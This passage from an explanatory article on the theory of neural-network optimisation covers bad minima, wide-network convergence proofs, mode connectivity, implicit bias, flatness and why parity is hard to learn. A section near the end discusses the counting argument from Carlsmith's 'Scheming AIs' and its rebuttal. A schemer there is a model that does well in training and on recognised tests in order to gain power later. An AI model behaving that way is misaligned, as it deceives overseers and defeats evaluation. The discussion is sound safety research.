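where ε is the length of the gradient, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and B limits the third derivative. Since ε was only a few billionths and λ was clearly positive, the loss was higher than L(w) everywhere on some tiny sphere around w. The lowest point inside that sphere must be a local minimum. In this way, they proved that bad minima exist for every n = k from 6 to 20. Gradient descent also ended in them more often as the networks grew, which is the opposite of what the random-function argument suggests.

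With one extra unit (n = k + 1), gradient descent found far fewer bad minima, and with two or more it found none, though Safran and Shamir warn that some may exist at larger sizes. The 2022 paper *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* proved that adding one or two units turns several infinite families of bad minima into saddles.

Splitting a ReLU unit in two can turn a local minimum into a saddle. Two units with half the original weights each give the same total output as the original unit. Changing their weights by equal and opposite amounts affects this total only for inputs near the point where the original unit switches on, and can only raise it. If the network's output was generally too low for those inputs, the loss falls, so the former minimum is now a saddle.

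More data can bring the problem back. In an experiment from *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), a network trained on 8,000 examples stopped at a loss of about 0.082 instead of fitting the data. Too large a step size can also keep a network from settling at a global minimum, but the loss levelled off just above 0.0815 when training continued with a shrinking step size, so the network was near a bad stationary point. This solution may still have predicted new data well, because the noise level in the data was 0.09, and a model that learned the true pattern and ignored the noise would have had about that loss.

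Large steps might help training avoid some bad minima, since gradient descent can't settle where the sharpness is above 2/η. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* repeats a speculation from 2018 that sharp minima far outnumber flat ones in neural networks. If so, large steps would rule out most minima, but those ruled out would not necessarily be the bad ones.

### Why very wide networks reach zero training loss

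For extremely wide networks there is a proof. Let z be the list of outputs on the n training examples, y the list of targets, and J the n × d matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each parameter. With the loss ½‖z − y‖², the gradient is Jᵀ(z − y), and a small step changes the errors e = z − y approximately as follows:

e ← (I − ηK)e, where K = JJᵀ

The n × n matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Each entry measures how strongly a step on one example moves the output for another. If K stays constant and its smallest eigenvalue λ is positive, each step with a small enough η multiplies the size of the error vector e by at most 1 − ηλ, so the loss goes to zero. There can't be a bad minimum where λ is positive, because the gradient Jᵀe is zero only when e is zero.

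Suppose there are two training examples and K has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.9, for the error the examples share, and 0.1, for the difference between their errors. With η = 0.5, each step multiplies the shared error by 0.05 and the difference by 0.95, so shrinking the difference a thousandfold takes 135 steps. If the two inputs were identical, the second eigenvalue would be zero and the network could never give them different outputs.

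Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that K stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. The reason is that each weight in a very wide network needs to move only a little. Consider m hidden units with the output

(1/√m) Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ)

where each aᵢ is 1 or −1 and the slope of φ is around 1. To raise the output by 1, each weight has to move by about 1/√m. With a million units, each weight moves by 0.001 and contributes a millionth of the change. If the second derivative of φ is at most 1, the curvature of φ changes the result by at most 0.0005. With 100 units, it could change it by 0.05. The wider the network, the closer it is to a linear function of its parameters along the whole training path.

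Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved a version for finite widths. They assume that no two training inputs are too close together and that the width exceeds some polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between inputs. The loss is then nearly convex in a large region around the random start, and gradient descent and SGD reach any training loss above zero. The result covers ReLU units, convolutional networks and residual networks. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gave a similar result at about the same time for full-batch training with smooth units. According to Allen-Zhu and colleagues, the width it requires grows exponentially with depth for fully connected networks but not for residual ones.

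These theorems can require networks far wider than any used in practice. Zou and Gu's *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2019) replaces a requirement of order n²⁴, where n is the number of training examples, with a milder one. For 1,000 examples, n²⁴ is 10⁷² units per layer. Kawaguchi and Huang's *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires only that the total number of parameters be proportional to the number of examples, up to a logarithmic factor. Many image classifiers are that large, but language models are not. K2-Horizon, for example, was trained on more than 600 tokens per parameter.

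### What the wide-network proof leaves out

If K never changes, the network only learns how to combine the features that its random starting weights provide. A feature is an intermediate quantity that the network computes from its input, such as whether an image contains an edge at a certain place. *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent* (Min, MacDonald and Vidal, 2024) reports that, in practice, such networks fail to learn good features and do poorly on new data. The proof therefore explains why gradient descent succeeds in a setting that lacks much of what makes deep networks useful.

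In ordinary training the weights move a long way and K changes with them, so its smallest eigenvalue could fall to zero. Min and colleagues describe results outside the wide-network regime as quite limited. Most of the results they review are for linear networks, where theorists can use quantities that stay constant during training.

On ½(vw − 1)², for example, K is v² + w². With infinitely small steps, v² and w² change at the same rate, so v² − w² stays constant. Since K is at least |v² − w²|, a run that starts at v = 2 and w = 0 has K ≥ 4 throughout and must reach zero loss. If a run starts at v = 1 and w = −1, v² − w² is zero, so this bound doesn't keep K above zero. The run converges to the saddle at (0, 0), where the loss is ½.

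### A condition that doesn't need a wide network

Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a test that uses only the region around the starting point w₀. The loss must never be negative. Let α be the smallest value of ‖∇L‖²/L within a distance r of w₀, leaving out points where the loss is already zero. If

4L(w₀) < r²α

then gradient descent with a small enough step size stays within that distance and converges to a point with zero loss. The theorem doesn't assume in advance that such a point exists.

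The condition ensures that the loss falls to zero without the parameters leaving the region. With infinitely small steps, √L falls by at least √α/2 for each unit of distance travelled, so the whole path is at most 2√(L(w₀)/α) long, which the condition makes less than r. Inside the region, the condition amounts to a local version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

For the loss L = ½(vw − 1)², the ratio ‖∇L‖²/L is 2(v² + w²). At (3, 0) the loss is ½, and within a distance of 1 from that point the ratio is at least 8. Since 2 is less than 8, the condition holds. At (0.1, 0.1) the condition fails for every r, even though gradient descent reaches zero loss from there, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

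Chatterjee verified the condition for networks of any fixed width and depth with smooth, increasing activation functions. The first-layer weights must start at zero, the other hidden weights must be positive and the output weights must be large. The training inputs must also be linearly independent, so there can't be more examples than numbers in each input. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so the theorem could cover at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training images. Chatterjee states that the result is not a guarantee for typical deep learning, where examples far outnumber input dimensions.

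For an ordinary random start, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of success is positive, and it can be tiny. In a small experiment with two hidden layers of five units, the special start led to fast, steady convergence, while standard random starts didn't consistently reach zero error in 4,000 steps. *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent with applications to deep neural networks* (2024) extends the approach to a continuous-time version of SGD, but doesn't prove that its condition holds for the same wide class of networks.

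### Joining separately trained networks

In 2018, two groups, one led by Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks. If bad minima were common, one might instead expect separate runs to end in isolated valleys of different depths. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that the loss usually doesn't stay low along straight paths unless researchers first account for the networks' symmetries.

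The usual measure is the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines as the highest loss on the straight line between two networks minus the average loss at the two ends. Two solutions can lie in the same valley even if the barrier between them is high. For the loss ½(vw − 1)², the curve vw = 1 joins the points (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10). The loss is zero all along this curve, but it is about 300 halfway along the straight line between the points. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such barriers can be arbitrarily large in certain networks.

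Symmetries can also make similar networks look different. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, moves the parameters a long way without changing what the network computes. Transformers have further symmetries, such as rotating the internal values in one layer and undoing the rotation in the next. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) used these symmetries to find straight paths with little or no loss barrier between separately trained GPT-2 models.

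Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied the idea to larger models. They transformed both networks in ways that kept their outputs the same, and trained the transformations to lower the loss along the line between them. These are the barriers for Pythia, a family of language models, and for a large image classifier:

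| Model | No alignment | Matching similar weights | Trained alignment of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |

A barrier of 4.60 means that the worst model on the line typically gives the correct token about a hundredth of the probability that the original models give it, while a barrier of 0.23 means it gives about four-fifths. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, another language model. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialisation or the course of training may matter as well as size. Width may also help without any alignment. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), widening the networks improved the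 merged model until it matched the originals.

These experiments suggest that many good solutions belong to one connected region, if equivalent networks are counted as the same. The experiments are weaker evidence about bad minima, because researchers compare networks that trained successfully, which normally excludes runs that stalled at a high loss.

### What is known about large language models

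Language models see most of their training text only once or a few times, and their loss never approaches zero. They don't seem to stop at any stationary point. A model whose gradient is still large isn't in a local minimum, and *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) found that the full gradient hardly shrank during GPT-2's training while the loss was still improving. The gradient did shrink for BERT, an older language model.

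Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how the shape of the loss changes during training in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, using models with 93 and 170 million parameters. The sharpness of the loss jumped after the first update, then fell steeply as the models moved into flatter regions. Later in training, small batches led to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones. Their explanation assumes that the model is by then close to a global minimum, which the experiments don't test.

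Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measured how sharply the loss curves during the training of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters. Computing the Hessian's largest eigenvalue would have been too slow, so they lengthened the step along each update until the loss rose. If the loss first rises at step size η_c, their measure of sharpness is 2/η_c, which equals S for the quadratic ½Sx². The sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and a further 50 billion tokens of more selective data.

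The later rise doesn't contradict the smaller experiments. Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, while OLMo-2's learning rate kept falling, which allowed training to remain stable at higher sharpness. Both studies measured the loss around the model as it trained, so neither can show whether a much better region exists elsewhere.

Finished models do lie in basins. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that moving a model's parameters in random directions barely changed its performance up to a certain distance, beyond which performance collapsed. The basins were clearer in larger models. Further training can still move a model out of such a basin. When Kalra and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 on mathematics, its score on the GSM8K problems was generally highest with steps large enough to leave the region of low pretraining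 loss, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was highest when it stayed inside that region.

### Is the final loss close to the global minimum?

When a small network fits every training example exactly, its loss is zero, so it has reached a global minimum. A language model's loss has no known minimum to compare it with. For example, a model that predicts fair coin flips can't have an average loss below 0.693, so a loss of 0.70 would be nearly perfect, but the same loss would be poor on a sequence with a simple pattern.

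A language model couldn't get its loss near zero by memorising the training text either. K2-Horizon's 35 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, hold 560 billion bits, or about 0.025 bits for each training token. The lowest loss it could reach therefore depends almost entirely on how unpredictable the text is, which nobody knows exactly, and on how well a network of that design can predict it.

Training the same network for longer, or with a better-tuned optimiser, often gives a lower loss, which shows that the earlier run stopped short of the global minimum. That run may have had further to descend, so it wasn't necessarily stuck. Showing that a run had come close to the global minimum would require a proof that no setting of the parameters gives a much lower loss, and no known method can provide one for a large language model.

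## Which of the many fitting solutions does it find?

In linear models, gradient descent predictably finds either the solution with the smallest weights or the one that separates two classes by the widest margin. In deep networks, the solution depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser, and theorists can predict it only in special cases. Random networks that happen to fit a small dataset also do fairly well on new data, so gradient descent can't be the only reason networks generalise.

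### Why the training loss leaves the choice open

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has zero loss, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer one pair over another. Yet different pairs can give different predictions for new inputs. For the input (1, 0), the weights (5, 0) predict 5, (3, 1) predict 3 and (1, 2) predict 1.

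Networks also have fitting solutions that fail on new data. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) describes finding some by adding a set of deliberately mislabelled examples to the training data. An overparameterised network can fit both sets, so it still classifies the original training images correctly but does badly on test images. Ordinary training from a random start didn't lead to such solutions. The tendency of training to reach some fitting solutions and not others is called implicit bias.

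### The solution with the smallest weights

Linear regression is the simplest case. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs and y the list of targets. The loss ½‖Xw − y‖² has the gradient

Xᵀ(Xw − y)

which is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. If gradient descent starts at zero, w is therefore always some combination of the training inputs.

Suppose the run converges to a fitting solution w*, and let w* + v be any other. Both fit the data, so Xv = 0, which means that v is perpendicular to every training input. It must then be perpendicular to w* as well, and by Pythagoras

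‖w* + v‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v‖²

So w* is the shortest of all the fitting solutions.

In the example, the gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times (1, 2). With η = 0.1, gradient descent moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the remaining distance to (1, 2). The solution (1, 2) has length 2.24, compared with 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0).

The starting point matters. A run from (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8), the closest fitting solution to where it began, because no update changes the part of w that is perpendicular to (1, 2). SGD has the same bias as full gradient descent here, since the gradient of any batch is also a combination of training inputs. But a method that rescales each slope separately can leave that span. These are the results for three methods that start from zero and take small enough steps:

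| Method | Solution | What it minimises here | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Sum of squared weights | 1 |
| Sign descent or Adam | (1.67, 1.67) | Largest weight | 1.67 |
| Changing only the weight with the steepest slope | (0, 2.5) | Sum of absolute weights | 0 |

### The same function with different parameters

The way a model uses its parameters also changes the bias. Min and colleagues describe a model that still computes a linear function, but with each weight written as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Gradient descent changes u and v instead of w. If every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same very large value, training on the example above ends near (1, 2). If they all start at the same tiny value, it ends near (0, 2.5), which uses only one of the inputs.

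This happens because the slope for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, so small parameters grow exponentially. The second input is twice as large as the first, so u₂ grows at twice the rate of u₁. By the time w₂ has grown enough to remove the error, w₁ has hardly changed.

Something similar happens when a model learns a matrix as a product UUᵀ from a small start. The target's largest singular values appear first. If they are 10 and 1, and the model's singular values start at one millionth, the larger reaches half its final size at time 0.8 and the smaller at time 6.9 (with infinitely small steps). Stopping at time 3 would give almost exactly the best approximation that uses only one singular value. If the model learned the matrix entries directly, both singular values would grow at the same relative rate.

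These biases toward sparse and low-rank solutions help when the true pattern is also sparse or low-rank. Min and colleagues caution that this method of proof works only for very specific network structures.

### The widest margin

Classification is different because the usual loss has no lowest point when a model can classify all the training data correctly. Let each label be 1 or −1, and multiply each input by its label. A linear classifier is then right about example n if w · xₙ is positive, and the logistic loss is

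L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−w · xₙ))

If w classifies every example correctly, doubling w lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction can settle.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. Let ŵ be the shortest weight vector for which ŵ · xₙ is at least 1 for every example. After t steps, the weights are

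w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The result holds for any starting point if the step size is small enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the parallel with regression, where the smallest norm picks out one solution in the same way.

The proof relies on the exponential. Once the weights are large, example n contributes about exp(−w · xₙ)xₙ to each update, so the examples nearest the boundary dominate. Suppose the inputs, already multiplied by their labels, are (1, 1) and (3, 0). The first step from zero is along (4, 1), but the maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), 31 degrees away. If the weights reach (5, 4), the two examples have scores of 9 and 15, and the exponential factor for (3, 0) is about 400 times smaller than for (1, 1). From then on, each update is almost exactly along (1, 1).

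The direction converges much more slowly than the loss, though. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no errors on its training data. They also note that the bias is specific to gradient descent and that Adam has a different one.

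Min and colleagues report a weaker result for deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, such as ReLU networks without added constants. Once such a network classifies all its training data correctly, its weights converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. That point need not have the largest margin, just as a stationary point need not be a minimum.

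Some experimental evidence supports this. According to *Position* (2026), Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li found in 2020 that margins kept growing relative to the size of the weights as they trained small image classifiers. But residual connections generally break the scaling property, and language models don't fit their pretraining text perfectly, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Flat minima

Another proposal is that gradient descent generalises well because it finds flat minima, where the loss stays low when the parameters change a little. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a flat minimum needs fewer digits to specify its weights, and that a solution with a short description should be less likely to overfit. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) offers a more geometric reason. A small change to the weights also moves the boundary between classes,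 and if that boundary passes close to the training examples, the change will misclassify some of them and raise the loss. Flatness is therefore a kind of wide margin between the boundary and the examples.

However, flatness depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output unchanged. For the loss ½(vw − 1)², the sharpness at a minimum is v² + w². It is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the two networks compute the same function and therefore generalise equally well.

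Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to show that a ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily high sharpness. Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected region where the loss stays within some tolerance doesn't help, since they proved that every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers is infinitely flat by that measure.

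The objection shows that sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises. It is weaker for comparisons between networks that training reaches, because the rescaled version gradient descent arrives at isn't arbitrary. With η = 0.1, it can't settle at (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is above the stability limit of 20. One could also compare functions by the sharpness of each one's flattest version, which is 2 in this example.

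The link between flatness and generalisation isn't universal. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (2022) found that it held for ReLU networks but failed for networks with Gaussian activation functions. In the synthetic tasks of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), both sharp and flat models generalised perfectly.

### Do networks need gradient descent to generalise?

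Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested whether the optimiser is responsible by removing it. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, they drew random weights until a network classified its whole training set correctly. This "guess and check" method is practical only for tiny datasets, because a random guess at 16 two-way labels has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. The networks they found did about as well on test data as networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the choice of optimiser. On this view, good solutions take up much more of the parameter space than bad ones.

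Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, between −1 and 1. This made the outputs so large that the loss was tiny as soon as the network classified every training example correctly, and training almost stopped before it could widen the margin. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because scaling the weights doesn't change which class a ReLU network chooses.

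Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD from the large starting weights | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Random networks that fit the data therefore did far better than chance (50%), but properly trained networks made less than a quarter as many errors. Making the networks wider improved the results of SGD but had little effect on those of guess and check. Making them deeper harmed both, so Peleg and Hein attributed the harm to the architecture.

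The good performance of random networks depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes it to the way standard networks turn weights into functions, with random weights tending to produce simple ones. Chiang and colleagues' results held under a different loss function, but disappeared with an architecture designed not to favour simple functions.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the answer can depend on a network's shape. The task is to recover a matrix from too few measurements, using a product of weight matrices. In the experiments, the target matrix had 25 entries but only one non-zero singular value, and there were 15 measurements.

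As the weight matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the data. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the target in a two-layer linear version. Good generalisation in this case therefore provably requires something better than random sampling.

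Adding layers has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices almost always has one dominant singular value, so nearly every guess that fits the data also has the right structure. For linear networks and a target of this kind, the chance that guess and check fails falls in inverse proportion to the depth. Peleg and Hein's image classifiers got worse with depth, so the theorem may not carry over to ordinary networks. Alexander and colleagues also point out that little can be concluded about small networks from their results, which contain unspecified constants.

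### What changes with the optimiser

Most reasonable optimisers find solutions that generalise to some extent. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compared 11 gradient methods and two others on one image classifier, and all did far better than a linear model. But networks with similar accuracy can still differ in other ways.

*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compared SGD with a version of L-BFGS and found that SGD's solutions were flatter, had lower loss barriers between them and generalised better. L-BFGS reached much lower training losses when allowed to overfit, but its minima were sharper and more isolated, so a lower training loss did not indicate a better solution.

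Even networks with statistically indistinguishable test losses can learn different functions, as *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found when it compared optimisers on financial data. Financial data are very noisy, so many functions predict them about equally well. The effect may be smaller on tasks where fewer functions predict the data well.

Sharpness also varies with the optimiser. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a small image classifier with many full-batch methods and found that the sharpness typically settled at 0.79 to 21 times the predicted stability limit. This is evidence about how training proceeds, and doesn't by itself show that the final networks behave differently.

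Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should design optimisers to produce solutions with particular properties, rather than judge them only by speed. In the linear example, changing only the method moved the prediction for (1, 0) from 0 to 1.67, which shows that this is possible in principle. It is less clear whether this matters much for large language models, because none of these experiments compared optimisers at that scale.

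### Counting the goals that fit

The same question underlies a dispute in AI safety. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers whether training could produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One reason to expect this is a counting argument:

1. To get high reward without scheming, a model needs fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training would help it to pursue that goal later.
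3. More of the possible models that get high reward are therefore schemers.
4. Other things equal, SGD will probably select one.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument, because SGD might favour one kind of model even if the other kind is far more numerous. If Bob likes Mexican food best, he may eat it even in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The conclusion of the hazy version is only that scheming deserves substantial weight, unless there is a reason training wouldn't select it.

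Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and about 10 to the power of 430 million functions get those 992 right. Almost all of these functions fail on the other problems, yet the network generalised. Belrose and Pope conclude that training doesn't sample solutions evenly, and that the hazy version fails for the same reason. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

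Some commenters on the essay objected that a sensible count would give simpler functions more weight, because more parameter settings produce them. The guess-and-check results support this. Random weights that fit 16 images usually classify new ones correctly, so counting parameter settings instead of functions doesn't predict hopeless overfitting. The comparison with addition therefore doesn't refute a weighted counting argument. But anyone making that argument would have to show that schemers make up most of the weighted total, and Peleg and Hein's results suggest that even this total wouldn't reliably predict what SGD finds.

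What one chooses to count can change the answer. A forum post from May 2026, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. The post still treats counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how training works.

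Test data reveal an overfitted network, but a scheming one would try to do well on any test it recognised. In a 2021 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was meant to collect was always there. Moving the coin in a small percentage of training episodes fixed the problem, because running right no longer always earned the reward. More varied training might not remove a schemer, since it would try to earn the reward in the new episodes too. But scheming takes extra computation, which might make training less likely to produce it.

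Implicit bias is a good reason to reject the strict counting argument, because the number of fitting solutions doesn't determine which one gradient descent reaches. But implicit bias isn't enough to justify a probability as low as 0.1%, because the proven biases concern weight size, margins and matrix rank, and nobody has shown which goals they would favour in a large model.

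## What can it fail to learn even when the network could represent it?

The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. A small network can compute any parity exactly, but gradient descent rarely finds the right weights when the subset is large, because the slopes are nearly the same whichever subset is correct. Bad local minima don't seem to be the cause. Training can succeed if the data include intermediate results. In most practical tasks, unlike in parity, partial progress reduces the error.

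### Parity on three bits

In this section, n is the number of input bits and k is the size of the secret subset. We write each 0 bit as 1 and each 1 bit as −1, so the correct answer is the product of the bits in the subset. This product is −1 when an odd number of those bits were originally 1.

Suppose there are three bits and the subset contains all of them, so the answer is b₁b₂b₃. A network that has found the first two bits can compute b₁b₂, but this doesn't help it:

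| b₁b₂ | b₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each row covers two of the eight possible inputs. The answer is 1 half the time whether b₁b₂ is 1 or −1, so the network can do no better than chance using b₁b₂ alone. If the task were a majority vote of the three bits, a prediction based on a single bit would be right 75% of the time.

If the network outputs c·b₁b₂, its average squared loss is ½(c² + 1), which has slope c, so gradient descent shrinks c to zero and discards the partial answer. Gradient descent moves c to 1 only once the network multiplies exactly the right three bits, because its output is then c·b₁b₂b₃ and its loss is ½(c − 1)².

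### Slopes that hardly depend on the answer

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units on randomly chosen parities of n-bit inputs. The networks were large enough to compute any of these parities. Learning became harder as n grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

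To explain this, they calculated how much the gradient depends on which parity is correct. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct answer and gᵢ(x) the slope of the output with respect to parameter i. With the squared loss, the slope of the loss for that parameter is the average over all inputs of

(p(x) − h(x))gᵢ(x)

Only the average of h(x)gᵢ(x), the correlation between h and gᵢ, depends on the correct answer. Any two different parities have zero correlation, because their product is another parity, which is 1 and −1 equally often. They therefore behave like perpendicular directions of length 1, and by Pythagoras the squared correlations of gᵢ with all 2ⁿ parities add up to the average of gᵢ². A typical parity gets only a 2ⁿth of that total. Adding up over the parameters gives

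average squared variation of the gradient ≤ G²/2ⁿ

where G² is the average squared length of the output's gradient.

For n = 50 and G = 1, the typical variation is 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is comparable to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic on numbers near 1. Batch noise would hide it too, since averaging noise of size 1 down to that level takes about 10¹⁵ examples, roughly the number of possible inputs. Training therefore follows almost the same path whichever parity is correct.

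The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help unless G becomes enormous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar result for smoothly distributed inputs instead of bits, when the target is a periodic function, such as a cosine, of an unknown weighted sum of the inputs. The variation then shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs and the size of those weights grow.

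### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns had proved a more general limit in the 1990s, using a model in which a learner receives only averages. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) defines a statistical query as a function φ with values between 0 and 1, together with a tolerance τ. The oracle that answers the query may return any number within τ of φ's average over the data distribution. When the data have labels, φ can depend on the label as well as the input. Full-batch gradient descent fits this model after rescaling, because every slope is an average over examples.

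Kearns proved that no algorithm can efficiently learn the class of all parities from statistical queries. "Efficiently" means that the number of queries and the required precision, 1/τ, grow at most polynomially in n.

The reason is again that parities are uncorrelated. A query can single out a parity only if its correlation with φ is larger than τ. The squared correlations add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ² parities meet this condition. For all the others, the oracle can give the same answer. With τ = 0.001, each query rules out fewer than a million subsets. There are about 10¹⁵ subsets of 50 bits, so a learner may need more than a billion queries.

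### What these limits leave out

Parity without noise is easy for an algorithm that can use individual examples. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be 1 for the bits in the secret subset and 0 for the others, and suppose the learner sees three examples:

- Input 110 has an even count, so v₁ + v₂ is even.
- Input 011 has an odd count, so v₂ + v₃ is odd.
- Input 111 has an even count, so v₁ + v₂ + v₃ is even.

Comparing the first and last equations shows that v₃ is 0. Then v₂ must be 1, and so must v₁. This is Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, applied to odd and even numbers. Slightly more than n random examples are usually enough. But the method fails if some labels are wrong. With 500 bits and 5% of the labels wrong, the chance that 500 equations are all correct is about 7 in a trillion. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for noisy parity in general.

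SGD can also get more information from individual examples than from an average. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon note in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that the gradients on a list of random inputs can be enough to reconstruct the parity. In *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), they suggested that carefully chosen initial weights would allow gradient methods to learn parities. The 2020 paper gives a construction in which SGD can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Each update writes information about an example into the weights, and the network is built so that later updates process that information.

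The construction requires small batches and precise arithmetic, so that individual examples have a detectable effect, and a network that nobody would use in practice. It shows that gradient descent can learn parity with some network, but it gives no reason to expect an ordinary network with random initial weights to succeed.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out two further gaps in Kearns's theorem. The theorem allows the oracle's errors to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas real gradient noise is random. It also shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, which doesn't explain why training also fails on a fixed one, such as the parity of all the bits.

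They proved that gradient descent can fail to learn a fixed parity, using networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian noise added to each step. A network with k + 1 hidden units can compute the parity exactly, which gives a loss of −1 under their loss function, while a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0. With standard random initial weights, the loss very probably stays within e^(−k/18) of 0 unless the number of steps is exponentially large in k. For almost all weights, a hidden unit is almost uncorrelated with the parity, so the slopes are tiny and training is close to a random walk.

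The constants in this theorem are weak, so for a million steps it guarantees nothing unless the subset has at least about 250 bits, whereas training in the earlier experiments stalled at around 30. The theorem therefore explains how the difficulty grows with k better than where it starts.

### Small subsets

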